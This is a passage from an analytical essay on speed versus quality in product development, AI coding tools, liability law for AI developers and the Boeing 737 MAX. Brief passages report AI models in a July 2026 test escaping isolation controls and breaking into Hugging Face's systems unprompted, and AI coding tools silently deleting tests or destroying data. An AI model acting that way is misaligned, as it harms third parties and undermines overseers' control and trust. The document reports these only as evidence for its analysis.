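| Poor (τ = 12) | 11.8 months, 63% | 7.3 months, 45% |
| Average (τ = 6) | 8.8 months, 77% | 5.9 months, 63% |
| Good (τ = 3) | 6.1 months, 87% | 4.4 months, 77% |

In each column, the faster firms have better products, so a survey of the three firms at the lower hazard rate would show speed and quality rising together. But the rows show that when a firm is under more pressure, it launches sooner with a worse product. If the firm with poor methods kept its own methods but copied the average firm's 8.8-month schedule, its quality would fall from 63 to 52 percent.

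Better methods can also hide the effect of a race on quality. Suppose the firm with poor methods adopts average ones just as the pressure from its rival doubles. Its development time halves, from 11.8 to 5.9 months, and its quality stays at 63 percent. An observer would see faster development with no loss of quality, but the average methods would have raised quality to 77 percent if the pressure had not increased.

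### Cars and mature software teams

The best-known evidence that firms differ in their methods comes from the car industry. *Product Development Performance* (Clark and Fujimoto, 1991) compared 29 development projects at 20 carmakers in Japan, the United States and Europe. Japanese firms took about a year less than the others to develop a comparable car and used little more than half the engineering hours. A few companies did well on speed, engineering hours and quality at once, but quality varied widely among the fast Japanese firms.

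The main study in software is *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000), which examined 30 software products from one large firm. Process maturity is how systematically an organisation plans, checks and improves its work, and assessors grade it on a scale called the Capability Maturity Model. Products built with more mature processes had higher quality. The processes themselves took more effort, but higher quality saved time and effort. These savings outweighed the added effort, so the net effect of maturity was a shorter schedule and less work.

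The time savings come from less rework. Suppose a project has 200 faults and each takes half a day to fix. A more disciplined process adds 20 days of planning and inspection. If it prevents 100 faults, it saves 50 days and the project finishes 30 days sooner. If it prevents only 30, it saves 15 days and the project finishes 5 days later. This assumes the team would have found and fixed those faults before launch. Preventing a fault that only customers would have found still benefits customers, but it doesn't bring the launch forward.

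In an earlier study, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (1998), Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan also linked better processes and higher quality to shorter schedules. They found savings in supporting work such as quality assurance, but were still examining the effect on maintenance after release.

Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organisations, all with the highest maturity rating. They found that most factors previously thought to determine effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects. This suggests that mature methods make projects more predictable, although the sample included no projects with lower ratings for comparison.

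### Surveys of development speed

Research on other kinds of products mostly measures commercial success, which depends on quality but also on price, marketing and timing. *Consequences of new product development speed* (Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin, 2013) is a meta-analysis that examined the link between speed and success in more detail than previous ones had. Faster development was associated with better performance, according to *PhD Defence*, a summary of Cankurtaran's dissertation from the Erasmus Research Institute of Management. But the methods of the underlying studies strongly affected both the size of the link and whether it was statistically significant. This is a serious qualification, because a real effect of speed shouldn't depend so much on how researchers study it.

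The link may also reverse at high speeds. *New product development speed*, a survey of 471 projects, found a curved relationship between speed and success. It tested for an inverted U, in which success rises up to some speed and falls beyond it. One proposed reason for the fall is that squeezing the same work into less time becomes increasingly costly, and how costly depends on how uncertain the project is.

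We would expect an inverted U between speed and success if many projects could speed up by removing waste and a few had already sped up beyond that. But the survey compares different projects, so the speed at which success peaks on average may not be the best speed for any one of them.

### Faster coding, more failed releases

Software companies have recently begun using AI tools that write code. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, runs the largest regular survey of how software teams perform. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, draws on nearly 5,000 respondents. The report measures *throughput*, which is how quickly and how often teams put changes into use, and *instability*, which combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

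DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth" because the two best of its seven groups of teams, which included 40 percent of respondents, did well on both. This compares different teams, as reading down a column of the table above does. It shows that a team with good methods can be fast and stable, but not that such a team could go even faster without more failures. Another 15 percent of respondents were in stable teams that released more slowly than most, and DORA's snapshot can't show what would happen if those teams sped up.

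DORA's own results on AI fit a trade-off between speed and stability rather well. In 2024, it estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent higher instability. In 2025, people who relied more on AI reported higher throughput but still higher instability. DORA checked whether instability did less damage when people used AI heavily, perhaps because they could repair faults sooner, and found no sign that it did.

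In June 2026 DORA published another report, on the financial return from AI coding tools. It warns that productivity dips at first while teams learn the tools, check the code more carefully and expand testing and approval to keep up, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026).

Automated testing records show a similar strain. CircleCI (2026), a company that sells software for building and testing code, analysed nearly 28 million test runs from September 2025. Average activity had risen 59 percent in a year, but it nearly doubled for the top 5 percent of teams and rose only 4 percent for the median team. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, adds that the median team did 15 percent more work on draft versions but 7 percent less on the main version, the one customers eventually get. Only 70.8 percent of runs on the main version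 succeeded, the lowest figure in five years.

A failed run is partly good news, because the checks have caught a fault before release. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports from newer CircleCI data that by August 2026 success rates had recovered and teams were running more checks, but most teams still weren't shipping any faster. CircleCI sells the kind of testing it says teams need, but it has no obvious commercial reason to report that its customers haven't sped up.

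### Twice the output and the same revert rate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed case of a company speeding up with AI. It follows a business-software firm over 28 months and analyses 196,212 *pull requests* by 802 developers. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer asks colleagues to accept. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year.

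Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among co-workers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, and stricter methods give a smaller effect, so it is more certain that AI raised output than by how much. The pull requests also became larger, so it is unlikely that developers just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

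Quality seemed to hold. The *revert rate*, the proportion of pull requests that undid earlier ones, fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged into the product as essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the share not merged rose from 9 to 15 percent.

Human review changed far more. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. Combined with the output figures, these percentages suggest that human reviewers commented on about 8 of each developer's pull requests a month before the change and about 9 after it, and that the number no person reviewed rose from about 2 to about 14.

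A steady revert rate is weak evidence that this did no damage, because faults can go unnoticed and a team may repair faulty code with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He et al. can't tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new. They found that, relative to other changes, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, but this test can't link a fix to the code it repaired.

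The figures also leave out faults that take a long time to appear. Output grew fastest near the end of the study, so much of the new code had been in use for only a few months. Code can become harder to maintain without anyone reverting it, and He and colleagues say they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

Severe faults are too rare to change the revert rate much. Suppose a company merges 200,000 changes and reverts 2,000 of them, or 1 percent. If less thorough review raised the number of severe faults from 20 to 60, and the company found and reverted every one, total reverts would rise to 2,040, or 1.02 percent. Chance alone would often change the total by more than that, so a manager watching the revert rate could easily miss that the danger from severe faults had tripled.

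Doubling the number of pull requests (requests to merge code) also doesn't necessarily halve the time to market. Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 companies and found that AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 percent, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. But each request took 49 percent longer to merge, and the rate at which companies finished planned tasks and major features did not change significantly. The single company may have gained more because it had many new projects and set no limit on spending for AI tools. Its gain was 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022, but only 12 percent in older ones, which could be due to chance.

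### Other reasons why speed and quality go together

Good management could explain why faster projects also turn out better. Good managers hire better engineers, set clear priorities and stop hopeless work early, which could improve both speed and quality even if speed itself does nothing for quality. Harter and colleagues avoid part of this problem by studying one firm. But if the firm's processes matured over the years, its later projects also had newer tools and more experienced staff, which could have improved both speed and quality too.

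Comparing the same people under different pressure gives a better test, and the lead scientists in Hill and Stein's study did worse work when they had more reason to fear a rival. He et al. also compare developers with their own past, but they study the arrival of a new tool. Their result shows what happens when the speed-quality frontier moves, and it can't show what a company would lose by rushing with the tools it already has.

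Surveys are also weakened by asking people to judge their own work. DORA relies on respondents' answers and measures AI adoption partly by how much they trust AI, so enthusiasts may credit AI with results it didn't produce. DORA cites an experiment by METR, a research organisation, in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed developers by 19 percent, though the developers believed they were 20 percent faster. Similarly, a manager who rates a project after it has sold well may remember it as quicker and more orderly than it was.

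Most studies of finished products also leave out the projects that firms abandoned. Suppose 60 of 100 hurried projects and 80 of 100 careful ones would produce a good product if finished. Firms may find hurried projects easier to drop because they have less money invested in them. If they abandon three-quarters of the bad hurried projects but only a quarter of the bad careful ones, 70 hurried products and 95 careful ones reach the market. Of these, 60 of the hurried products (86 percent) and 80 of the careful ones (84 percent) are good. Hurrying would then look slightly better, although it made a bad product twice as likely.

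The claim that better methods can improve both speed and quality still holds up despite these doubts, because such methods can plausibly reduce rework and evidence from more than one industry supports the claim. There is much weaker evidence that a firm already using its methods well can go faster without giving anything up.

### Which AI safety work saves time

Safety work can bring an AI developer's launch forward in two main ways. It may prevent rework before launch, or it may make the model useful enough to sell sooner.

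Teaching a model to follow instructions can make it a better product with little extra computing. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained versions of its GPT-3 model on people's judgements of its answers. People preferred the answers of one trained model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, this training took less than 2 percent of the computing used in the original training. Even a developer with no interest in safety would have had good reason to do it.

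In the same experiment, the trained models produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did when users asked for it, so a more useful model isn't always a safer one. A model that follows instructions is safer for a user who wants something harmless, but it may be more dangerous to others when the user means harm.

Finding a fault early should save development time and also improve the product if the fault would have annoyed customers. Gene Kim, a software author who wrote the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, describes AI coding tools that silently deleted tests or destroyed working data. A company developing such a tool can correct this behaviour before building other features on top of it if it finds the problem early, and buyers will notice the improvement. Evidence from ordinary software supports this, but nobody seems to have measured how much time finding faults early saves in developing a large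 AI model.

Other safety work protects people who are not customers, or guards against events that most customers will never see. For example, a developer might test whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The test takes time and leaves the product unchanged if the model passes, and if it fails, the developer must add safeguards that ordinary buyers have little reason to pay for.

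Such safeguards have measurable drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop users from extracting dangerous information. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and made it refuse another 0.38 percent of requests in ordinary use. Testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to defeat an earlier version. Better filters could reduce these drawbacks, just as better methods ease other trade-offs, but someone has to fund their development.

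Careful human review takes time even when it finds nothing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. The company kept up with its target by letting more changes bypass human review, and the figures it was tracking did not visibly worsen. An AI developer with a launch date to meet could also let more work bypass its safety reviewers when they fall behind.

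Competition may therefore change what kind of safety work a developer does, even if it spends as much on safety overall. If a rival is about to launch, for example, a developer might move ten researchers from testing whether its model could help someone build weapons to improving how well the model follows instructions. Its safety budget would stay the same and its customers would get a more reliable model, but the public would have less protection.

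## Who bears the cost of a defect

A firm's *internalized loss* is the part of the harm from a defect that it bears itself, through lost sales, repairs, liability or damage to its reputation. The rest, which others bear, is the *external loss*. In the software-testing example, an external loss on each fault was enough to make the firm release its program two weeks early.

A firm can end up paying for a defect in several ways, each of which works only under certain conditions.

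| Channel | What the firm pays | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Buyers choose another product | Buyers can see the fault before they buy |
| Warranty | Repairs, refunds and replacements | The fault appears before the warranty ends |
| Reputation | Later sales, and the higher price of a trusted name | Buyers find out, and the firm still has something to sell |
| Liability | Damages to victims | Victims can prove their case, and the firm can pay |
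| Regulation | The cost of complying, and fines | The regulator knows what to require and can check it |

### What buyers can see

A producer can gain sales by making a better product even if many buyers can't judge quality. Metrick and Zeckhauser show that when only some buyers can tell good products from bad, both kinds may sell at the same price, but the better producer sells more. They report this pattern for mutual funds and cars.

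A seller may still choose the wrong quality when every buyer can see it. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced the problem to the price, which carries no information about how much quality is worth to buyers who would have bought anyway. (Sibly's later reformulation, *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (2003), classes this as a full-information model.)

Suppose a firm with no production costs has 1,000 possible buyers and charges them all the same price. Of these, 600 would pay up to $130 and 400 would pay up to $100, so the firm earns most by charging $100 and selling to everyone. Its engineers propose an improvement worth $30 to each of the 600 buyers but only $5 to each of the 400. The firm can add only $5 to the price without losing the 400, so the improvement brings in $5,000. If it costs $15,000, the firm turns it down, even though it is worth $20,000 to buyers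 in total.

The firm can also spend too much on quality. If the less keen buyers valued the improvement at $30 and the keener ones at $5, the firm could charge everyone $130 and gain $30,000 from an improvement worth $15,000 to its buyers. To correct either mistake, a regulator would need to know the average value of quality across all buyers, which Spence calls a difficult informational question.

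### What buyers find out later

A warranty makes the firm pay for some faults that buyers can't see at purchase. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) gives the example of a washing machine that its owner expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one. For the other nine, the owner has to rely on the maker's reputation.

The published version of that paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), explains why good products must then sell for more than they cost to make. A firm with a good reputation can always cheat once, by charging its usual high price for the cheapest product it can legally make and leaving the market before buyers notice. Buyers can trust the firm only if it would earn at least as much by continuing to sell good products.

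Let c be the cost of making a good product, c₀ the cost of making the worst one allowed, and r the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover what they bought. The price has to be

c + r(c − c₀).

If a good product costs $100 to make, the worst costs $60, and buyers need a year to find out which they bought, then at 5 percent interest the price is $102. A firm that passes off the worst product as a good one earns $42 once, which is also the present value of the $2 a year it would earn indefinitely by selling the good one. The $2 is also a 5 percent return on the $40 the firm lost building its reputation, when it was unknown and had to sell a $100 product for $60.

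If buyers need five years to find out, the price rises to $111. It rises much further if they may never find out. Shapiro mentions safety features as hard to judge even after purchase, and in his formula the premium is inversely proportional to the chance of discovery. For a product that costs $100 to make, the price has to be $120 if the chance of discovery is 10 percent each year, and $300 if it is 1 percent. As the premium rises, some buyers switch to worse products and others stop buying.

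A minimum standard makes reputation work better because it leaves the firm less to gain by cheating. Raising the worst allowed product from $60 to $80 halves the premium in every case, but it also removes the cheap product that some buyers wanted.

Reputation can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly. In *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983), buyers are unsure of quality even after using the product, but good firms still have more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied. This works only if a defect leaves customers dissatisfied. People who renew a chatbot subscription every month soon notice if it gets worse at their work, but they are unlikely to notice whether it would help a stranger make a weapon.

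### A firm that cannot pay in full

A firm can be liable for harm that buyers never notice, because the victim doesn't have to be a customer. Under *strict liability*, the firm pays whenever it causes the harm, while under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under both rules, the firm's assets limit how much it can pay.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a firm that can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. The socially best level of care minimises spending on care plus the probability of an accident times the harm. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm can lose only those assets, so it minimises spending on care plus the probability of an accident times its assets, and takes too little care.

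Suppose launching a month early earns a developer $50 million and adds a 1 percent chance of $10 billion in harm. A developer that would have to pay in full expects to lose $100 million, so it waits. A developer with $2 billion in assets can lose at most $2 billion, so it expects to lose $20 million and launches early. It would do the same if the harm were $1 trillion. In this example, any developer with less than $5 billion in assets launches early.

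A very large company would pay for all of this disaster, but it couldn't cover the full loss from a big enough one. A company worth $500 billion would take into account only a fifth of a $2.5 trillion loss. Victims might also collect far less than the company's market value, since much of that value may be expected profits that the disaster would wipe out.

The same problem affects how carefully a firm works once it has decided to go ahead. Suppose a $15 million test would halve the chance of the disaster. The test is worth $50 million to society but only $10 million to the firm with $2 billion, so the firm skips it. Under a negligence rule that required the test, the firm would run it, because doing so would free it from liability and remove its whole expected payment of $20 million. It would then launch early with a remaining 0.5 percent chance of disaster, which costs society an expected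 $50 million, as much as the early launch earns.

Shavell concluded that a negligence rule gives such firms a stronger incentive to take care. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses that ranking when care costs money, although in this example the negligence rule still produces more care. In practice, the advantage also depends on the court knowing which tests a careful developer would have run.

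### When the harm is a catastrophe

Ordinary defects can be very expensive for the firm responsible, as Boeing and Samsung found. The firm may even lose more than society does, because if buyers switch to a competitor, the competitor gains much of what the firm loses.

A catastrophe weakens most of the channels in the table at the same time, because its victims may have no purchase to cancel and no warranty to claim on. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past controls intended to isolate them, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Because the harm came from a test, no buyer could have punished it by choosing a different product.

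Reputation also depends on a developer's record, which doesn't reveal the risk of a rare disaster until one happens. A developer that takes a 1 percent risk of disaster ten times has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, and buyers then can't distinguish it from a careful developer. If a disaster does happen and destroys the firm or its market, there are no later sales for buyers to withhold. The fear of losing future profits may restrain the firm beforehand, but only up to the value of those profits.

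Competitors can lose too, if regulators close the market or frightened buyers abandon it. The table divides the harm from three hypothetical failures among the firm, its rivals and everyone else. In each case, launching early earns the firm $50 million, none of it taken from rivals, and carries a 1 percent chance of the failure. Losses are in billions of dollars.

| Failure | Firm | Rivals | Everyone else | Best for the firm | Best for all firms together | Best for society |
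|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers switch to rivals | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Regulators close the market | 2 | 4 | 4 | Launch | Wait | Wait |
| Outsiders suffer most of the harm | 2 | 1 | 7 | Launch | Launch | Wait |

In the second row, the firms would gain by agreeing among themselves to wait, even if none of them cared about the public. In the third row they wouldn't, although the total harm is the same. An industry agreement can therefore deal with harm to rivals, but it can't be relied on where most of the loss falls on outsiders. AI race models differ in their assumptions about how much of a shared loss each laboratory takes into account.

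### Making developers pay, or insure

If developers don't pay for the harm they may cause, one remedy is to make them pay more of it. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the most developed case for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024). He accepts that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. He therefore proposes *punitive damages*, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where payment is still possible.

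The developer with $2 billion, for example, could not pay for $8 billion of the possible harm, which at a 1 percent chance is an expected shortfall of $80 million. Suppose the early launch also carries a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident of a similar kind. If a court added $800 million in punitive damages for each smaller accident, the developer's expected payment would rise by $80 million, to about $100 million, and the developer would then wait.

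The remedy works only if smaller accidents are much more common than disasters. If the smaller accident also had only a 1 percent chance, the punitive damages would have to be $8 billion, and the developer couldn't pay them. The smaller accidents must also have the same causes as the disaster. Suppose the developer could prevent the smaller accidents for $20 million without making the disaster any less likely. It would avoid the punitive damages, launch early and still come out $10 million ahead.

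Weil concedes that liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate such "warning shots" without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to reduce the smaller harm also reduces the catastrophic risk. This condition seems to me the weakest point of the plan, because a court would have to make that technical judgement about systems that their own developers don't fully understand.

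Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of assets more directly. An insurer that covered the whole $10 billion at a fair price would charge the developer $100 million for launching early, so the developer would wait. The developer wouldn't buy that cover voluntarily, because $80 million of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

Insurance makes a firm more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Otherwise, Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, insurance weakens the incentive to take care. If the premium is the same with or without the $15 million test, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to run it. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets avoids this problem, but it may exclude small firms that could pay for the expected harm, though not the worst case.

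*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Competitors can probably judge better than an ordinary insurer whether a developer has been careful, and they would have money at stake. But a mutual insurer can pay out only what its members put in or can raise, and a catastrophe that hurt the whole industry would reduce that amount just when victims needed it.

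By early 2026 Weil was combining strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks into one framework, as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes.

Weil's critics include Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. His reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), argues that liability better addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. Shavell's analysis partly supports both sides. Regulation works before any harm occurs and doesn't depend on a firm's assets, but its effectiveness is limited by what the regulator knows. A firm that obeys the rules also pays nothing for the risk that remains,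 so it may still launch when it shouldn't.

Strict liability also faces practical objections. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect is plausible because a developer that is liable for what customers do with its model may prefer to do the work itself.

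### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product subject to strict liability. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive covers cloud services and counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

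A claimant under the directive must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the firm refuses. A firm can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the directive removes the old financial caps on liability, although a firm's assets still limit what victims can collect.

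EU countries had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Italy has gone further with a separate decree, in force since 30 September, that gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation and lets them sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

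The directive covers fewer kinds of loss than a model of an AI race would need to include. Only natural persons can claim, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't cover money lost through an AI agent's mistakes. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fall outside it for two reasons: the victim was a company, and the harm came from internal tests instead of a product on the market. A victim in that position would have to bring a different claim under national law, such as one based on fault, which the directive still allows.

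Outside the EU, the law is less settled. The United Kingdom's Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability, but it doesn't expect to report until late 2027. In the United States, Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes the need to prove negligence as one of the main weaknesses of current law. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI fits American law's existing rules for ultrahazardous activities, which impose strict liability for work such as blasting that stays dangerous however careful people are.

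The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers AI testing and development, and such an act might apply to a case like Hugging Face's. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

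## Launch pressure and product failure: the Boeing 737 MAX, the Galaxy Note 7 and larger samples

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone are common examples of how racing a competitor can lead to product failure. Each company was competing closely with one rival and lost billions of dollars when its product failed. The evidence of launch pressure is much better for Boeing, because congressional investigators obtained its internal emails, while the evidence for Samsung comes mainly from the press.

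### An old airliner with new engines

The fullest account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to rely more on the emails and test results the report reproduces than on its conclusions.

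In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's European rival, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. In the spring of 2011 its chief executive reportedly warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260, half of them A320neos. It also pledged to buy 100 current-model 737s and, if Boeing agreed to build them, 100 with new engines. By the end of August Boeing had launched the new version, the 737 MAX, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines.

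One analyst estimated at the time that a new airliner would cost about $10 billion to develop and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion. In Cohen and colleagues' model, a stronger rival changes how long a firm works on its product. Boeing instead responded to Airbus by choosing a different product that it could develop sooner and more cheaply.

### Software that pilots didn't know about

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS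 could push the nose down when it wasn't too high.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Southwest had in effect negotiated a penalty for Boeing if pilots needed more training, even though buyers are supposed to reward quality. However, Southwest did not know what the training would have had to cover.

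The House committee traced how the goal affected the design. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers about the test. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might bring more certification work and training. Managers also rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed indicator that pilots could compare with the measured speed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

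In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds to move the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

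### Two crashes in five months

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and it began carrying passengers that May. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading kept triggering MCAS, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, until the pilots could no longer recover.

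The first crash had other causes besides Boeing's software. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor. Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) summarises the rest as inadequate training and maintenance problems. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before the crash. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the crew of flight 610 had no warning.

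In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash. Launch pressure can't explain the decision to keep it flying, because the MAX had already been in service for 19 months. Withdrawing a product already in use is expensive for its maker and customers, which may make regulators hesitate.

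### How much of this was haste?

Boeing's managers pushed the schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room for milestones such as the first flight, and the chief project engineer received stock options after that flight. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory that assembled the MAX, wrote that production pressure was harming quality and that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He met the head of the 737 programme and suggested halting production, as the military would. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. But Pierson's evidence is about assembly, while the errors that the crash investigations traced to Boeing were mainly in design and training.

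Some decisions that look hasty had more to do with money. To lower costs, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to the electronics have broken something else. The test pilot's slow reaction came more than four years before certification, so Boeing had plenty of time to respond. Its wish to avoid simulator training explains its silence better than a shortage of time does.

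Haste more plausibly affected the 2016 redesign. After giving MCAS more power, Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. The aircraft had already made its first flight, and finding a serious problem at that stage could have delayed certification. Overlapping design and testing makes this kind of omission more likely, because the design can change after its safety analysis is done, as it did with MCAS. But the committee established only that Boeing didn't repeat the analysis, so it is an inference that someone skipped it to save time.

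The old design also caused difficulties. Its low airframe would have had the same problem with large engines on any timetable. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a modern alerting system that ranks warnings for the crew. Boeing persuaded the FAA to let the MAX do without one because fitting it would be impractical and expensive. These effects are hard to separate from those of rivalry, since Boeing had kept the old airframe to compete with Airbus.

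Weak oversight seems easier to separate from launch pressure. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to *authorized representatives*, Boeing employees who act on the regulator's behalf. At least four of them knew about the test pilot's result, and none reported it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". Boeing's 787, an entirely new aircraft, had battery fires in 2013, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found inadequate FAA oversight there too. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. A rule requiring every developer to test its products would do little if the people checking the tests worked for the developer and feared for their careers.

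Boeing's own financial interest might have been enough to justify more care. By January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Set against a discount to Southwest of at most $391 million, hiding the problem would have paid only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than about 2 percentage points. (Boeing also hoped to save money with other airlines, which would raise that figure.)

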